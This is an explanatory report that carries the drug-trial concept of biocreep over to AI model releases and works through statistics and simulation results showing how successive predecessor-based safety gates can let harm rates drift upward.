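# Biocreep and safety drift across successive AI model releases

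## What biocreep is and how it could apply to AI models

Biocreep is a cumulative loss of effect over a series of clinical trials in which each newly accepted treatment becomes the standard for judging the next. It can happen when regulators accept a new drug because it is not much worse than an existing one. One such step may harm patients very little, but if each new drug is slightly worse than the last, the losses add up, and no single trial shows the total. The concern comes from biostatistics and drug regulation, and people have raised it most strongly about antibiotics.

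AI developers face a similar decision. A company that replaces its chatbot every few months has to judge whether each new version is safe enough to release, and the version already in use is an obvious comparison. If the rule is that the new version must not be much more harmful than the last, small increases in harm might add up the way small drops in cure rate do.

### Why some trials do without a placebo

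The cleanest way to find out whether a drug works is to give it to randomly chosen patients and give the rest a placebo, an inert treatment that looks the same. *Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) calls this the ideal design, partly because it needs the fewest patients to detect an effect. But when an existing drug prevents death or permanent injury, doctors cannot ethically withhold it for the sake of a trial. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to drug companies, gives this as the usual reason for not using a placebo. Every patient then receives either the new drug or the existing treatment, called the active control.

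The company often has no reason to expect its drug to beat the active control. The drug may cure about as many people but have milder side effects or an easier dosing schedule. A non-inferiority trial suits this case because it tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by less than a stated amount.

*New Drug Approval* (2010), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that a trial without a placebo group measures the new drug only relative to the active control. Statisticians can only estimate how much better the drug is than a placebo, using older trials that compared the active control with a placebo.

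### The margin and the test

The stated amount is called the margin, usually written M, and is the largest loss against the reference that the test allows. Let C be the share of patients whom the active control cures and T the share whom the new drug cures. The trial starts from the presumption that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, C − T ≥ M, so the company must produce data strong enough to reject this in favour of C − T < M.

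Because a trial observes only a sample of patients, statisticians put a 95% confidence interval around the observed difference, a range that probably contains the true difference. The new drug passes if the upper end of the interval for C − T, and not just the observed difference, is below M. If the true difference equals M, the drug will still pass by luck about one time in forty.

The FDA caps the margin M at the active control's whole advantage over a placebo. If the active control cures 40% of patients and a placebo cures 30%, ruling out a loss of 10 points shows only that the new drug has some effect. To show that the new drug keeps at least half of the benefit, the trial would have to rule out a loss of 5 points. In antibiotic trials, where treated patients usually do far better than untreated ones, margins of 10 to 15 points are common.

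In principle, clinical judgement about how much loss patients can bear decides the margin within that limit. D'Agostino and colleagues, who advised companies on these trials, wrote that they had never seen it do so. There is pressure to choose a wider margin because the trial then needs fewer patients and costs less. By their calculation, a trial of two drugs that each succeed in 70% of patients needs about 400 patients with a margin of 15 points and about 900 with a margin of 10.

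A new drug can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse than the old one. Suppose that 2,000 patients take the old drug and 80% recover, while 2,000 take the new one and 76% recover. The observed loss is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 6.6. If the margin is 10 points, the new drug passes because the whole interval is below 10. But the whole interval is also above zero, so the same data show, by the ordinary statistical standard, that the new drug is worse. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes a result of this kind as both "non-inferior" and "inferior". The two labels are compatible because the data rule out a loss as large as 10 points but still show a smaller one.

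Small trials can miss this loss of effectiveness. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) gives the example of a 300-patient trial with a margin of 15 percentage points, in which the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients. The new drug can pass with an observed cure rate 5.9 points lower than the standard's. If its true cure rate is 10 points lower, so that 30% of patients go uncured instead of 20%, it still has an 18% chance of passing.

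### How small losses become biocreep

Letting one drug pass this way may be reasonable if it has milder side effects. It becomes a problem when that drug is used as the active control in the next trial.

If a drug cures 80% of patients and each later drug is 10 points worse than the one before it, the second cures 70%, the third 60% and the fourth 50%. A 10-point loss is realistic, since that was the most common margin among the approvals that GAO examined. Each later drug is within 10 points of its active control, but the fourth is 30 points worse than the first. If half of all patients would have recovered without treatment, the fourth drug is worthless. Nobody in the last trial would see this, because the third drug was nearly worthless too and there was no placebo group.

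GAO describes biocreep as the concern that generations of drugs approved on non-inferiority trials, with a new active control each time, could lead to "the adoption of decreasingly effective drugs" and eventually to drugs "no more effective than a placebo". The idea is much older than GAO's report. According to GAO, FDA told companies in 1992 guidance to consult the agency about their choice of active control to avoid biocreep, and D’Agostino and colleagues treated the term as established in 2003.

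Early accounts of biocreep differ on its cause. D'Agostino and colleagues blamed the choice of comparator, since a slightly inferior treatment can become the active control in the next trial, and this can repeat. They thought the problem was easy to avoid by always comparing with the best treatment available. Fleming emphasized wide margins, and warned that two or three generations of trials with such margins could bring ineffective drugs to market. GAO accepted that poorly designed trials are especially prone to biocreep, but held that a series of well-designed ones could also produce it, since none of them measures the drug's effect against a placebo. GAO's view seems stronger, because choosing the best comparator requires knowing which drug is best, and that is uncertain after several trials without a placebo or a common reference.

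The rule allows the decline from 80 to 50, but that decline is unlikely. With a margin of 10 points, a drug that is truly 10 points worse has only a one-in-forty (2.5%) chance of passing, and the chain requires three such passes in a row. Wider margins and careless trial conduct make each pass more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if just 10% of participants end up on the other group's treatment, the chance of a wrong pass can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, because the mixing makes the two groups look alike.

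Fleming also describes a chain that had begun to form among antifungal drugs for patients with fever and dangerously few white blood cells. The first drug came into use in the 1970s, based on trials with fewer than 100 patients. The second matched it, with each drug succeeding in 49% of patients. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second, and the confidence interval for the loss ran from 0.1 to 12 percentage points. An FDA advisory committee found the evidence inadequate in October 2001. Voriconazole would have passed with a margin of 15 points, and it could then have been the active control for a fourth drug.

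In that case, the committee stopped the chain. GAO found no evidence of biocreep in the approvals it reviewed, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). The concern is still current, though. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on trials of migraine prevention, a field with several similar drugs on the market, warns that small slippages could pass unnoticed from one drug generation to the next.

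### The constancy assumption

The constancy assumption is that the active control works as well in the current trial as it did when it was shown to be effective. A non-inferiority trial without a placebo group cannot check this, so if the assumption is false, a new drug can perform almost as well as the active control and still be ineffective.

Fleming's example is the antibiotic vancomycin, which was established as effective before resistant bacteria became widespread. Suppose a company now tests a new antibiotic against it in a hospital where resistance is common. Both drugs often fail, at about the same rate, so the new one passes. The antifungal trials show a milder version of the problem. The second drug in that series had a success rate of 49% in one trial and 30.1% in the next, and Fleming attributes much of the drop to a change in the definition of persistent fever. Comparing voriconazole's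 23.7% with the older 49% would therefore mean comparing two definitions as well as two drugs. In the simulations in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010), biocreep was rare except when the constancy assumption failed.

### From drugs to models

In the AI version of biocreep, a model takes the place of the drug, and its release takes the place of approval. The previous model, or predecessor, serves as the active control. The share of patients who stay ill becomes the harm rate, which is the share of a defined set of test prompts or tasks on which a model produces a harmful result. If a developer gives a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it provides harmful help with 20 of them, its harm rate on that set is 2%. A different set of requests could give a different rate for the same model.

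A predecessor gate is a release rule that passes a model if its harm rate exceeds the previous model's by no more than a set margin. Under drug-trial standards, the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase would have to be below that margin. A laxer developer might pass any model whose harm rate shows no statistically significant increase. This reverses the burden of proof, because the fewer prompts the developer runs, the harder any increase is to detect.

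If the first model has a harm rate of 2% and each successor adds one percentage point, the most the gate allows, the next three models have rates of 3%, 4% and 5%. The fourth model's harm rate is then two and a half times the first's on the same prompts. The share of uncured patients in the drug example grew by the same factor, from 20% to 50%. In this report, safety drift means a rise in the true harm rate over several releases, each of which passed its own gate. The definition uses the true rate because measured rates vary from test to test, so a rise in the scores alone could be noise.

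Medicine has a precedent for using this kind of test to measure harm instead of cure. Fleming describes a trial designed to test whether the painkiller celecoxib raises the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by a third or more compared with naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial called for roughly 7,000 patients in each group, followed for more than two years on average. But FDA's 2016 guidance expressly excludes safety comparisons, so the best-known rules for choosing a margin do not transfer directly to a harm rate.

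Researchers have already applied the idea of biocreep to software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies biocreep in updates to medical algorithms, and notes that software is fast and easy to change, while drugs and conventional devices are often difficult to change. A developer can therefore release many versions of a model in the time it takes for one new drug to join a class. Successive versions from one developer also resemble a case described in *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, in which researchers shorten a course of treatment step by step and use each shorter course that passes as the control for the next. Each change is easy to approve because it is a modest revision of something already in use.

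The constancy assumption also has a counterpart in AI testing. A developer who compares a new model's score with the old model's score published a year earlier assumes that the prompts, grading and test conditions have stayed the same. Running both models side by side removes that problem but not the one Fleming saw with vancomycin. If users have since found new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, these may work equally often on both models, and the new one would then pass.

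The analogy is weaker in one respect. Drug researchers must give up the placebo for ethical reasons, but nobody comes to harm if a developer runs an old model, or one with no safety training, through the same prompts in a closed test. Developers therefore choose to use a predecessor gate and could choose a different one. The gate also tolerates small increases in harm but doesn't cause them, so there will be no drift if each new model is actually safer than the last. Drift occurs only if something else makes new versions slightly worse, such as a developer's willingness to accept a little more harm in return for a model that is more capable or refuses fewer innocent requests. It remains to be shown whether every release can pass its gate while the harm rate climbs, and whether developers' current tests would reveal it.

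## How much harm a chain of small losses can add

Suppose a developer's first model has a harm rate of 1.0% and ten more models follow, each of which must pass a predecessor gate with a margin of 0.2 percentage points. The gate follows drug-trial standards, so a model whose harm rate has truly increased by exactly 0.2 points has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. The harm rate and margin are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for other values.

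### The worst case

The relation "safer than" is transitive, meaning that if model B is safer than model A, and model C is safer than model B, then C is safer than A. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* applies this property to a series of benchmarks, each better than the last. A model that beats the latest benchmark doesn't need to be compared separately with the older ones.

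The relation "worse by less than 0.2 percentage points" is not transitive. If three successive models have harm rates of 1.0%, 1.15% and 1.3%, each new model is worse than the one before by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the third is worse than the first by 0.3. Schumi and Wittes describe the same pattern with three drugs.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives an upper limit on the harm rate. Let p₀ be the first model's true harm rate, p₁ and p₂ the rates of the next two models, and M the margin. If every gate's verdict is correct, then p₁ < p₀ + M and p₂ < p₁ + M, so p₂ < p₀ + 2M. After k releases, the harm rate is below p₀ + kM. With a starting rate of 1.0%, a margin of 0.2 percentage points and ten releases, the limit is 1.0 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.0%, three times the starting rate.

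The limit is higher if the developer sets the margin as a percentage of the predecessor's harm rate. Relative margins are common when the outcome is rare, and the celecoxib trial that Fleming describes used a relative margin of one third. In the example, a 20% margin allows the same 0.2 points at the first release, but the allowance grows with the harm rate. After ten releases the limit is 1.0 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2%. The ninth release could already be at 5.2%, so the tenth alone could add a full percentage point, as much as the first model's entire harm rate.

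The first model would give 10,000 harmful answers on a million prompts of the tested kind. The eleventh could give almost 30,000 under the fixed margin and almost 62,000 under the relative one. If the developer had compared every model with the first, the rise in the harmful-answer rate would have stayed below 0.2 points, however many models followed.

These limits show what the rule allows if its verdicts are correct. A chain of ten models, each worse by the full margin, would pass every test by luck only about once in 10¹⁶ attempts, which is too rare to matter. Models with smaller losses pass far more often, at a rate that depends on the size of the test.

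### How often a worse model passes

Let p be the predecessor's true harm rate, q the new model's, and n the number of prompts that the developer gives to each. The observed difference between the two models varies from one sample of prompts to another, and its typical error, called the standard error, is

SE = √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n].

The new model passes if the observed increase plus 1.96 standard errors is below the margin. The chance of this is

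P(pass) = Φ((M − (q − p)) / SE − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x.

The formula is approximate because it treats the observed difference as normally distributed. This is reasonable here because each model will give several hundred harmful answers in a test of the size used below. The formula also assumes that the developer draws separate random prompts for each model. If both models answer the same prompts, their results will usually be correlated, and a smaller test can give the same precision.

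A developer would want a model that is exactly as safe as its predecessor to have a good chance of passing. For an 80% chance, the usual target, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

prompts per model, which comes to about 39,000. This is a large test because harmful answers are rare and the margin is small. Halving the margin to 0.1 points would cut the worst case after ten releases from 3.0% to 2.0%, but it would take about 155,000 prompts per model.

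A safer model needs much less testing to pass. With the original margin, a model with a harm rate of 0.9% has an 80% chance of passing with about 16,000 prompts. Fleming makes the same observation about antibiotics. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a trial of two equally good drugs needs 672 patients for a 90% chance of success, but 374 are enough if the new drug's cure rate is 3 percentage points higher.

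A candidate whose true harm rate is 1.1% is worse than its predecessor by half the margin. With 39,000 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.073 points, so the candidate passes only if its observed increase is below 0.2 − 1.96 × 0.073, or about 0.057 points. Its true increase is 0.1 points, so it passes only when sampling error makes the increase look small enough, which happens about 28% of the time.

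The table gives the chance of passing for other true differences, starting from a harm rate of 1.0%. The last column shows the chance that a candidate passes at least once in five independent tests.

| True change in harm rate (percentage points) | One test, 39,000 prompts per model | One test, 195,000 prompts per model | Up to five tests, 39,000 prompts per model each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (safer) | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
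| 0 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |
| +0.05 | 55% | over 99% | 98% |
| +0.1 | 28% | 87% | 80% |
| +0.15 | 10% | 33% | 41% |
| +0.2 (the margin) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12% |

These figures assume that whoever marks the answers, a person or a program, recognises harm reliably. If the marker catches only 70% of the harmful answers from either model, a true increase of 0.1 points looks like 0.07, and the candidate's chance of passing with 39,000 prompts rises from 28% to about 57%. For a candidate that is worse by the full margin, the chance rises from 2.5% to about 16%. The worst-case harm rate rises too, because a measured loss of 0.2 points now corresponds to a true loss of 0.29. Ten such losses would take the harm rate to almost 3.9%.

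Patients who switch treatments have a similar effect in drug trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* follows a chain of four trials in which each new treatment is 10 points less effective than the last. If 30% of the patients in each group switch, the fourth treatment has a 7% chance of becoming the standard of care, although it is 40 points less effective than the original.

### Why more prompts do not stop the drift

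A larger test measures small losses more precisely, but it also makes a candidate whose loss is smaller than the margin more likely to pass, because the gate checks only whether the loss is below the margin. A candidate that is worse by 0.1 points meets that condition. With 195,000 prompts per model, five times as many as before, the standard error falls to 0.033 points and the candidate passes if its observed increase is below about 0.136 points. Its chance of passing rises from 28% to about 87%.

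Suppose that the developer puts forward ten candidates in turn, each worse than the model in service by 0.1 points, and discards any that fail. With the smaller test, about 2.8 of them pass on average, and the harm rate ends near 1.28%. With the larger test, about 8.7 pass and it ends near 1.87%. (This assumes that the developer adds prompts as the harm rate rises, to keep the test equally precise. With the number held at 195,000, a step from 1.9% to 2.0% would pass only about 62% of the time.)

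The smaller test gives some protection against these candidates only because it is too imprecise to clear them. It also rejects one in five candidates that are just as safe as their predecessor, which a developer under pressure to release will not accept for long. With a large enough test, a candidate with any loss below the margin is almost certain to pass. At about 17 million prompts per model, even a candidate that is worse by 0.19 points would pass 80% of the time. The 3.0% limit was practically unreachable with small tests, but it becomes a realistic outcome with very large ones if the candidates are bad enough.

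By contrast, the laxer rule, which passes any model without a statistically significant increase in harm, becomes less likely to pass a slightly worse model as the sample grows. A candidate that is 0.1 points worse passes about 95% of the time with 2,000 prompts per model, 72% with 39,000 and 13% with 195,000.

A developer could require a model to pass both rules. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper on experiments that compare versions of a software product, recommends this kind of combination for measures that a change must not worsen. It adds an inferiority test to the non-inferiority test to guard against margins that are wider than necessary. In the example, the candidate would pass both rules 28% of the time with 39,000 prompts and 13% of the time with 195,000.

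The second rule makes no difference here until the test uses roughly 80,000 prompts per model. In a smaller test, the confidence interval is too wide to fit between zero and the margin, so no result can satisfy the margin and also show a significant increase. Fleming gives a medical example. The celecoxib trial was to continue until 508 patients had suffered one of the events it counted. With 1,000 such patients, he notes, the trial could have shown celecoxib to be both non-inferior and inferior to naproxen.

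The combined rule is an improvement, but smaller losses can still accumulate. With 195,000 prompts, a candidate that is worse by 0.05 points would pass about two times in three.

### Repeated tries

A developer whose model fails the gate can adjust the model slightly and test it again. If the adjustment doesn't change the true harm rate, the second test gives the model another chance to pass by luck. If the model has a 28% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of five is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 80%.

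This calculation requires the tests to be independent, so each one needs fresh prompts. Running the same model on the same prompts again would mostly reproduce the first result. Also, a developer who has seen which prompts the model failed can fix those answers without making the model safer in general.

Five tests of 39,000 prompts per model use 195,000 in total, the same number as the single large test. A candidate that is worse by 0.1 points has a similar chance of passing either way, 80% if it needs to pass only one of the five tests and 87% with the single test. A candidate that is worse by the full margin passes the single test only 2.5% of the time, but it passes at least one of the five 12% of the time. A developer who runs five tests can keep the intended error rate by pooling all the results into one analysis instead of counting only the best.

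Statisticians can correct for repeated tries by making each test stricter. If each of the five tests has an error rate of 0.5% instead of 2.5%, the overall chance of passing a candidate that is worse by the full margin returns to about 2.5%. But the candidate that is worse by 0.1 points still has about a 45% chance of passing at least once, because the margin was meant to exclude only larger losses.

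If the developer keeps trying until ten such models have passed, the harm rate reaches 2.0% regardless of the size of the test. The smaller test only slows this down, because each release takes an average of 3.6 tries instead of the 1.2 needed with the larger test.

### When the harm rate rises at all

We have assumed so far that every candidate is worse than its predecessor. A developer trying to improve its models will presumably also produce some safer candidates, which the gate treats differently from worse ones.

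Suppose that half of the candidates are safer than the model in service by 0.1 points and half are worse by the same amount. With 39,000 prompts per model, 99% of the safer ones pass but only 28% of the others. A rejected candidate leaves the harm rate unchanged, so the average change per candidate is

0.5 × (−0.1) × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.28 ≈ −0.036 points.

If candidates are as likely to be safer by a given amount as worse by that amount, the harm rate falls slowly under a predecessor gate, even one with a generous margin. The safer candidate always has the better chance of passing.

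The filter is weaker in practice than in this example, where 22% of the models that pass are worse than their predecessors. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimate that the margins used in real drug trials would reduce the share of worse treatments only from 50% to 36%.

The harm rate therefore rises only if candidates tend to be worse than their predecessors, and how strong that tendency must be depends on the test. If every change raises or lowers the harm rate by 0.1 points, then with 39,000 prompts per model the rate rises only if more than about 78% of the candidates are worse than their predecessors. With 195,000 prompts, 54% is enough, because most of the worse candidates pass the larger test along with the safer ones. A developer who runs very large tests therefore has more reason to worry about a slight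 tendency toward harm, unless the margin shrinks as the test grows.

A developer can create a push this strong without being careless. For example, its training runs might be as likely to make a model safer as more harmful, but the more harmful versions might also be more helpful. If the developer trains three versions and submits the most helpful one to the gate, that version will be more harmful than its predecessor seven times in eight (87.5%), since it is safer only when all three are. That is enough to raise the harm rate even with the smaller test. Choosing between two versions gives 75%, which is enough with the larger test but not quite with the smaller. Real trade-offs between harm and helpfulness are unlikely to be this strict, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they show how ordinary product choices can bias a neutral process.

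Pressure to cut costs can also make successive versions worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* gives the example of a manufacturer who uses fewer input variables or a less complex model to make a product simpler or cheaper. The resulting updates may be well meant but still worse. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* discusses trials of ever shorter treatment courses, where the aim of shortening treatment creates a similar pressure.

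Small losses can add up even when every update must improve something, as the medical-software paper shows. Its rule covers two measures, the share of sick patients whom the software identifies and the share of healthy patients whom it clears. An update may lose up to 5 points on either measure but must improve at least one. In one simulation, each proposed update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the next update does the reverse. Each update is acceptable compared with the one before it, but every pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points. A chatbot's safety and helpfulness could both decline in the same way if its developer alternately trades a little of one for the other and each trade loses more than it gains.

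A long decline also requires the candidates to get worse along with the standard. Drug companies may draw their candidates from a stock of compounds whose quality does not depend on the current active control. In that case, if the standard slips, the next candidate will probably be better than it, and the chain recovers. This helps explain why the standard in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations tended to move up and down instead of falling steadily.

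In one setting where the constancy assumption already failed, no series of trials led to the approval of an ineffective drug as long as the average quality of the candidates stayed fixed. When that average instead moved with the current standard, staying slightly below it, 23% of the series led to such an approval. A developer who builds each model by modifying the last one is closer to the second case, because a flaw that gets through one gate is part of the starting point for the next model.

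## Which conditions produce biocreep in simulated trials

In a simulation, researchers choose every drug's true effect, so they can count how often a series of trials leads to the approval of a bad one. Everson-Stewart and Emerson used this method and found that biocreep was rare unless the constancy assumption failed. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, used a stricter definition of harm and found that the risk can be great even when the assumption holds.

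### A chain with a link to placebo

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of 11 trials. The first trial in each series compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the next ten compared a new drug with one already approved. Every trial had 500 patients per group and ended once 100, 376 or 500 patients had suffered the event the drugs were meant to prevent, such as death. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of settings.

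A drug's effect was its hazard ratio, defined here as the event rate among patients on placebo divided by the rate among patients on the drug. A drug that does nothing has a ratio of 1, and the first drug's true ratio was 1.5. Drugs with a ratio of 1.10 or less counted as ineffective, and those below 1 also counted as harmful. The later drugs' ratios varied around an average of 1.5, 1.36 or 1.17. The 1.36 average represents companies that modify an existing molecule to reduce its side effects and lose a little efficacy in the process, while 1.17 represents a more pessimistic view of drug development.

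Only the first trial had a placebo group, so each later drug's effect against placebo was estimated by combining the results of old and new trials, which statisticians call a synthesis method. Suppose the current standard has a ratio of 1.5 against placebo, and patients on it suffer events at 0.9 times the rate of patients on the new drug. The new drug's ratio against placebo is then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. If the new drug becomes the standard, the next calculation starts from 1.35.

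To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the standard's effect on a logarithmic scale. Let s be the logarithm of the standard's estimated ratio against placebo. Let d be the logarithm of the new drug's estimated ratio against the standard, which is negative if the new drug looks worse. The new drug's effect against placebo is s + d, and this must exceed s/2 by more than chance could explain. The drug passes if

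d + s/2 > 1.96 × √(V_d + V_s/4),

where V_d and V_s are the variances of the two estimates, a measure of their uncertainty. An estimate from a single trial has a variance of about 4 divided by the number of events.

This is a strict test. If each trial has 100 events and the first drug's estimated ratio is exactly 1.5, the right-hand side is 0.44 and s/2 is 0.20, so d must be at least 0.24. The new drug therefore has to look clearly better than the old one to pass, with patients on the old drug having events at about 1.27 times the rate of patients on the new one. With 500 events, the new drug has to look about equally good. In a similar lung cancer example from Everson-Stewart and Emerson, the newer drug pemetrexed would have to look 1% better than docetaxel to pass a trial with 400 events.

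In most of the simulations, a drug that passed became the next active control only if its estimated effect against placebo was also higher than the current standard's.

### Results when constancy holds

When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6.0% of series and a harmful one in at most 1.0%. Both maximums occurred in trials with 100 events and candidates with the lowest average effect. With 500 events, they fell to 1.0% and 0.1%. In 17 of the 27 combinations of settings, no ineffective drug was approved in any series.

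The worst case had a medium spread of candidate effects, with 28% of candidates ineffective. A much wider spread with the same average made about 45% of candidates ineffective, but only 1.1% of series approved an ineffective drug. The wider spread also produced some drugs far better than the first, and once one of these became the standard, an ineffective drug had little chance of passing.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson describe one setting in detail, with an average candidate ratio of 1.36, a medium spread and 100 events per trial. After the eleventh trial, the median standard still had a true ratio of 1.50. About 5% of series ended with a standard at 1.29 or lower, and about 5% with one at 1.70 or higher. Standards did not generally decline, but the test passed 5.3% of the drugs it should have rejected, about twice the intended 2.5%.

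### When the control loses its effect

Everson-Stewart and Emerson broke the constancy assumption by dividing patients into those who respond to this class of drugs and those who don't, then changing the share of responders between trials. In one version, the share varied at random around an average of 77%. In the other, it fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as could happen if patients who have found a drug that works for them stop volunteering for trials.

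The worst-case share of series in which an ineffective drug was approved rose from 6.0% to 13.3% under random variation and to 16.3% under the steady decline. Under the decline, up to 4.9% of series included the approval of a harmful drug. Increasing trial size from 100 to 500 events cut the worst-case share of series with an ineffective drug approved from 13.3% to 3.5% under random variation, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% under the decline.

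A larger trial compares the two drugs more precisely, but it cannot correct an outdated estimate of how well the control works. If the first drug remains the standard throughout and its average effect is proportional to the share of responders, its effect on the logarithmic scale falls from about 0.385 in the first trial to 0.18 in the last. The rule allows a new drug to lose half of the original effect, or 0.19, which is slightly more than the control's entire effect in the last trial, so a drug with no effect would meet the requirement.

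The 50% rule therefore protects patients until the control has lost about half of its effect, which in this example happens only in the eleventh trial. In the setting described above, but with a falling share of responders, 19 of the 1,000 series approved an ineffective drug. None did so before the fifth trial, and 7 of them first did so in the eleventh. This timing fits the explanation, although other errors also have more time to build up in a long chain.

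Simulations in which the constancy assumption fails may be closer to normal practice than those in which it holds. Liu, Li and Odem-Davis argue in *On robustness of noninferiority clinical trial designs against bias, variability, and nonconstancy* that researchers generally cannot justify the assumption and often have clear reasons to expect a loss of efficacy over time. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) lists other reasons the assumption can fail, including better care alongside the drug, changes in diagnosis and new trial endpoints.

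### Errors in the first estimate

Every later estimate in the chain builds on the first trial, so an error there affects all of them. The first drug's true ratio was about 1.5 in every series. Its estimated ratio averaged about 1.93 in the 19 series that approved an ineffective drug, compared with 1.74 in the other series. In the two series that approved a harmful drug, the estimate averaged 2.16.

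Overestimating the old drug's effect makes the test easier because the new drug gets credit for all of the inflated effect but has to keep only half of it. With 100 events and an estimated ratio of 1.74 for the old drug, the new drug passes only if the old drug's event rate is at least 18% higher than its own. If the estimate is 2.16, 5% higher is enough.

Even the series without a bad approval started from an overestimate of the first drug's effect. This would happen if a series continued only when its first trial was statistically significant. A trial with 100 events has only about an even chance of a significant result for a drug this effective, and in most of the trials that succeed, luck made the drug look better than it is.

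Later trials can add the same kind of error, because a drug becomes the standard by looking good in a trial, and part of that result may be luck. The series in which an ineffective drug was approved had an average of 5.7 standards, compared with 3.2 in the rest.

A developer could make a similar mistake by testing its first model thoroughly and then treating later models as safe because they resemble it. If the first test missed a type of harm, comparing later models on the same test will miss it too.

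### Ignoring the uncertainty

Each change of standard adds another trial's error to the estimated effect against placebo. With 100 events per trial, the threshold on the right-hand side of the formula rises from 0.44 for the first new drug to 0.62 after five changes of standard. Later drugs therefore need stronger results to pass, unless the standard's estimated effect rises too. If researchers treat the standard's effect as exactly known, they leave out V_s and the threshold stays at 0.39.

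Everson-Stewart and Emerson write that this mistake led to an ineffective approval in as many as 48% of series and a harmful one in 36%. But the highest rates in their results table are 44.0% and 35.9%, and these occurred only in settings where the average quality of the candidates also followed the standard. When the candidates came from a fixed pool, the highest rates were 30.7% and 13.5%.

The table below gives the highest rates for each condition, all from trials with 100 events. The two rates for a condition sometimes come from different settings.

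| Condition | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Constant drug effects | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of responders varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Share of responders falls steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Share falls, and candidates follow the standard | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| Share falls, and researchers ignore the control's uncertainty | 30.7% | 13.5% |
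| Share falls, candidates follow the standard, and researchers ignore the uncertainty | 44.0% | 35.9% |

The high rates for candidates that follow the standard depend on those candidates being worse than it on average. When they averaged the same effect as the standard and varied little, only 0.2% of series approved an ineffective drug, even with a falling share of responders. When the lowest-quality candidates varied widely, letting them follow the standard cut the rate from 8.2% to 6.9%, probably because an unusually good drug then improved all later candidates.

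### Why this does not clear a predecessor gate

Biocreep was rare in these simulations under a much stricter rule than a predecessor gate. The synthesis method keeps an estimate of each drug's total effect, so earlier measured losses count against later candidates, while a predecessor gate measures only the change since the last release. Most of the simulations also replaced the standard only with a drug that looked better, whereas a predecessor gate makes every released model the next reference, even if it looked slightly worse than the one before.

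In the simulations, the margin of allowed loss was half of the standard's estimated effect, so it shrank as that estimate fell. If every verdict were correct, the ratio could fall from the original 1.5 to just above 1.22, 1.11 and 1.05 over three successive drugs. The third drug would be ineffective by the study's definition, but none would be worse than a placebo. A fixed margin would allow the same loss at every step, so enough steps could make the drugs worse than a placebo.

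Everson-Stewart and Emerson did not simulate a fixed margin, but they expected one to give similar results, with some variation. That may be reasonable for a narrow margin, but it is harder to accept for a wide one that stays the same while the standard gets weaker.

A developer could imitate the synthesis method by adding up the measured changes since its first model. In the earlier example, each gate used 39,000 prompts per model and a margin of 0.2 percentage points. With fresh prompts at every gate, the standard error of the total would grow to about 0.23 points after ten releases. To show that the latest model was less than 0.2 points worse than the first, the measured changes would have to add up to an improvement of about 0.25 points. Testing the first model again alongside the latest one would give a standard error of only about 0.07 points.

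### When a smaller loss counts as harm

Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted a failure only when an approved drug was little or no better than a placebo. That is a low standard for a disease that doctors can already treat well. In the earlier example of declining antibiotics, the second drug leaves ten more patients in every hundred uncured than the first, but it would not count as a failure because it is still clearly effective.

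Odem-Davis and Fleming simulated a setting in which approving a drug counts as harm if the drug keeps less than a set proportion of the active control's effect. They give the example of community-acquired bacterial pneumonia, for which a new antibiotic could be meaningfully worse than the best current one and still beat a placebo. With this definition, they found that the risk of approving insufficiently effective drugs may be great even when the active control's effect is constant across trials.

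Everson-Stewart and Emerson's results also look worse by a stricter definition. In the setting they describe in detail, with constant drug effects, only 0.6% of series included the approval of an ineffective drug, but about 5% of the approved drugs kept less than half of the first drug's effect. Each series had about 2.25 approvals after the first drug, so there were roughly 11 of these weaker drugs per 100 series.

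Odem-Davis and Fleming identify three contributors to the risk of biocreep that researchers can change: the choice of active control, the margin, and bias in the estimate of the control's effect. They recommend using the best available treatment as the control and basing the margin on its estimated effect, with allowances for uncertainty and likely bias, so that some of the effect is preserved. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that margins for migraine drugs draw at least partly on the control's placebo-controlled trials, not only on an earlier comparison with another drug.

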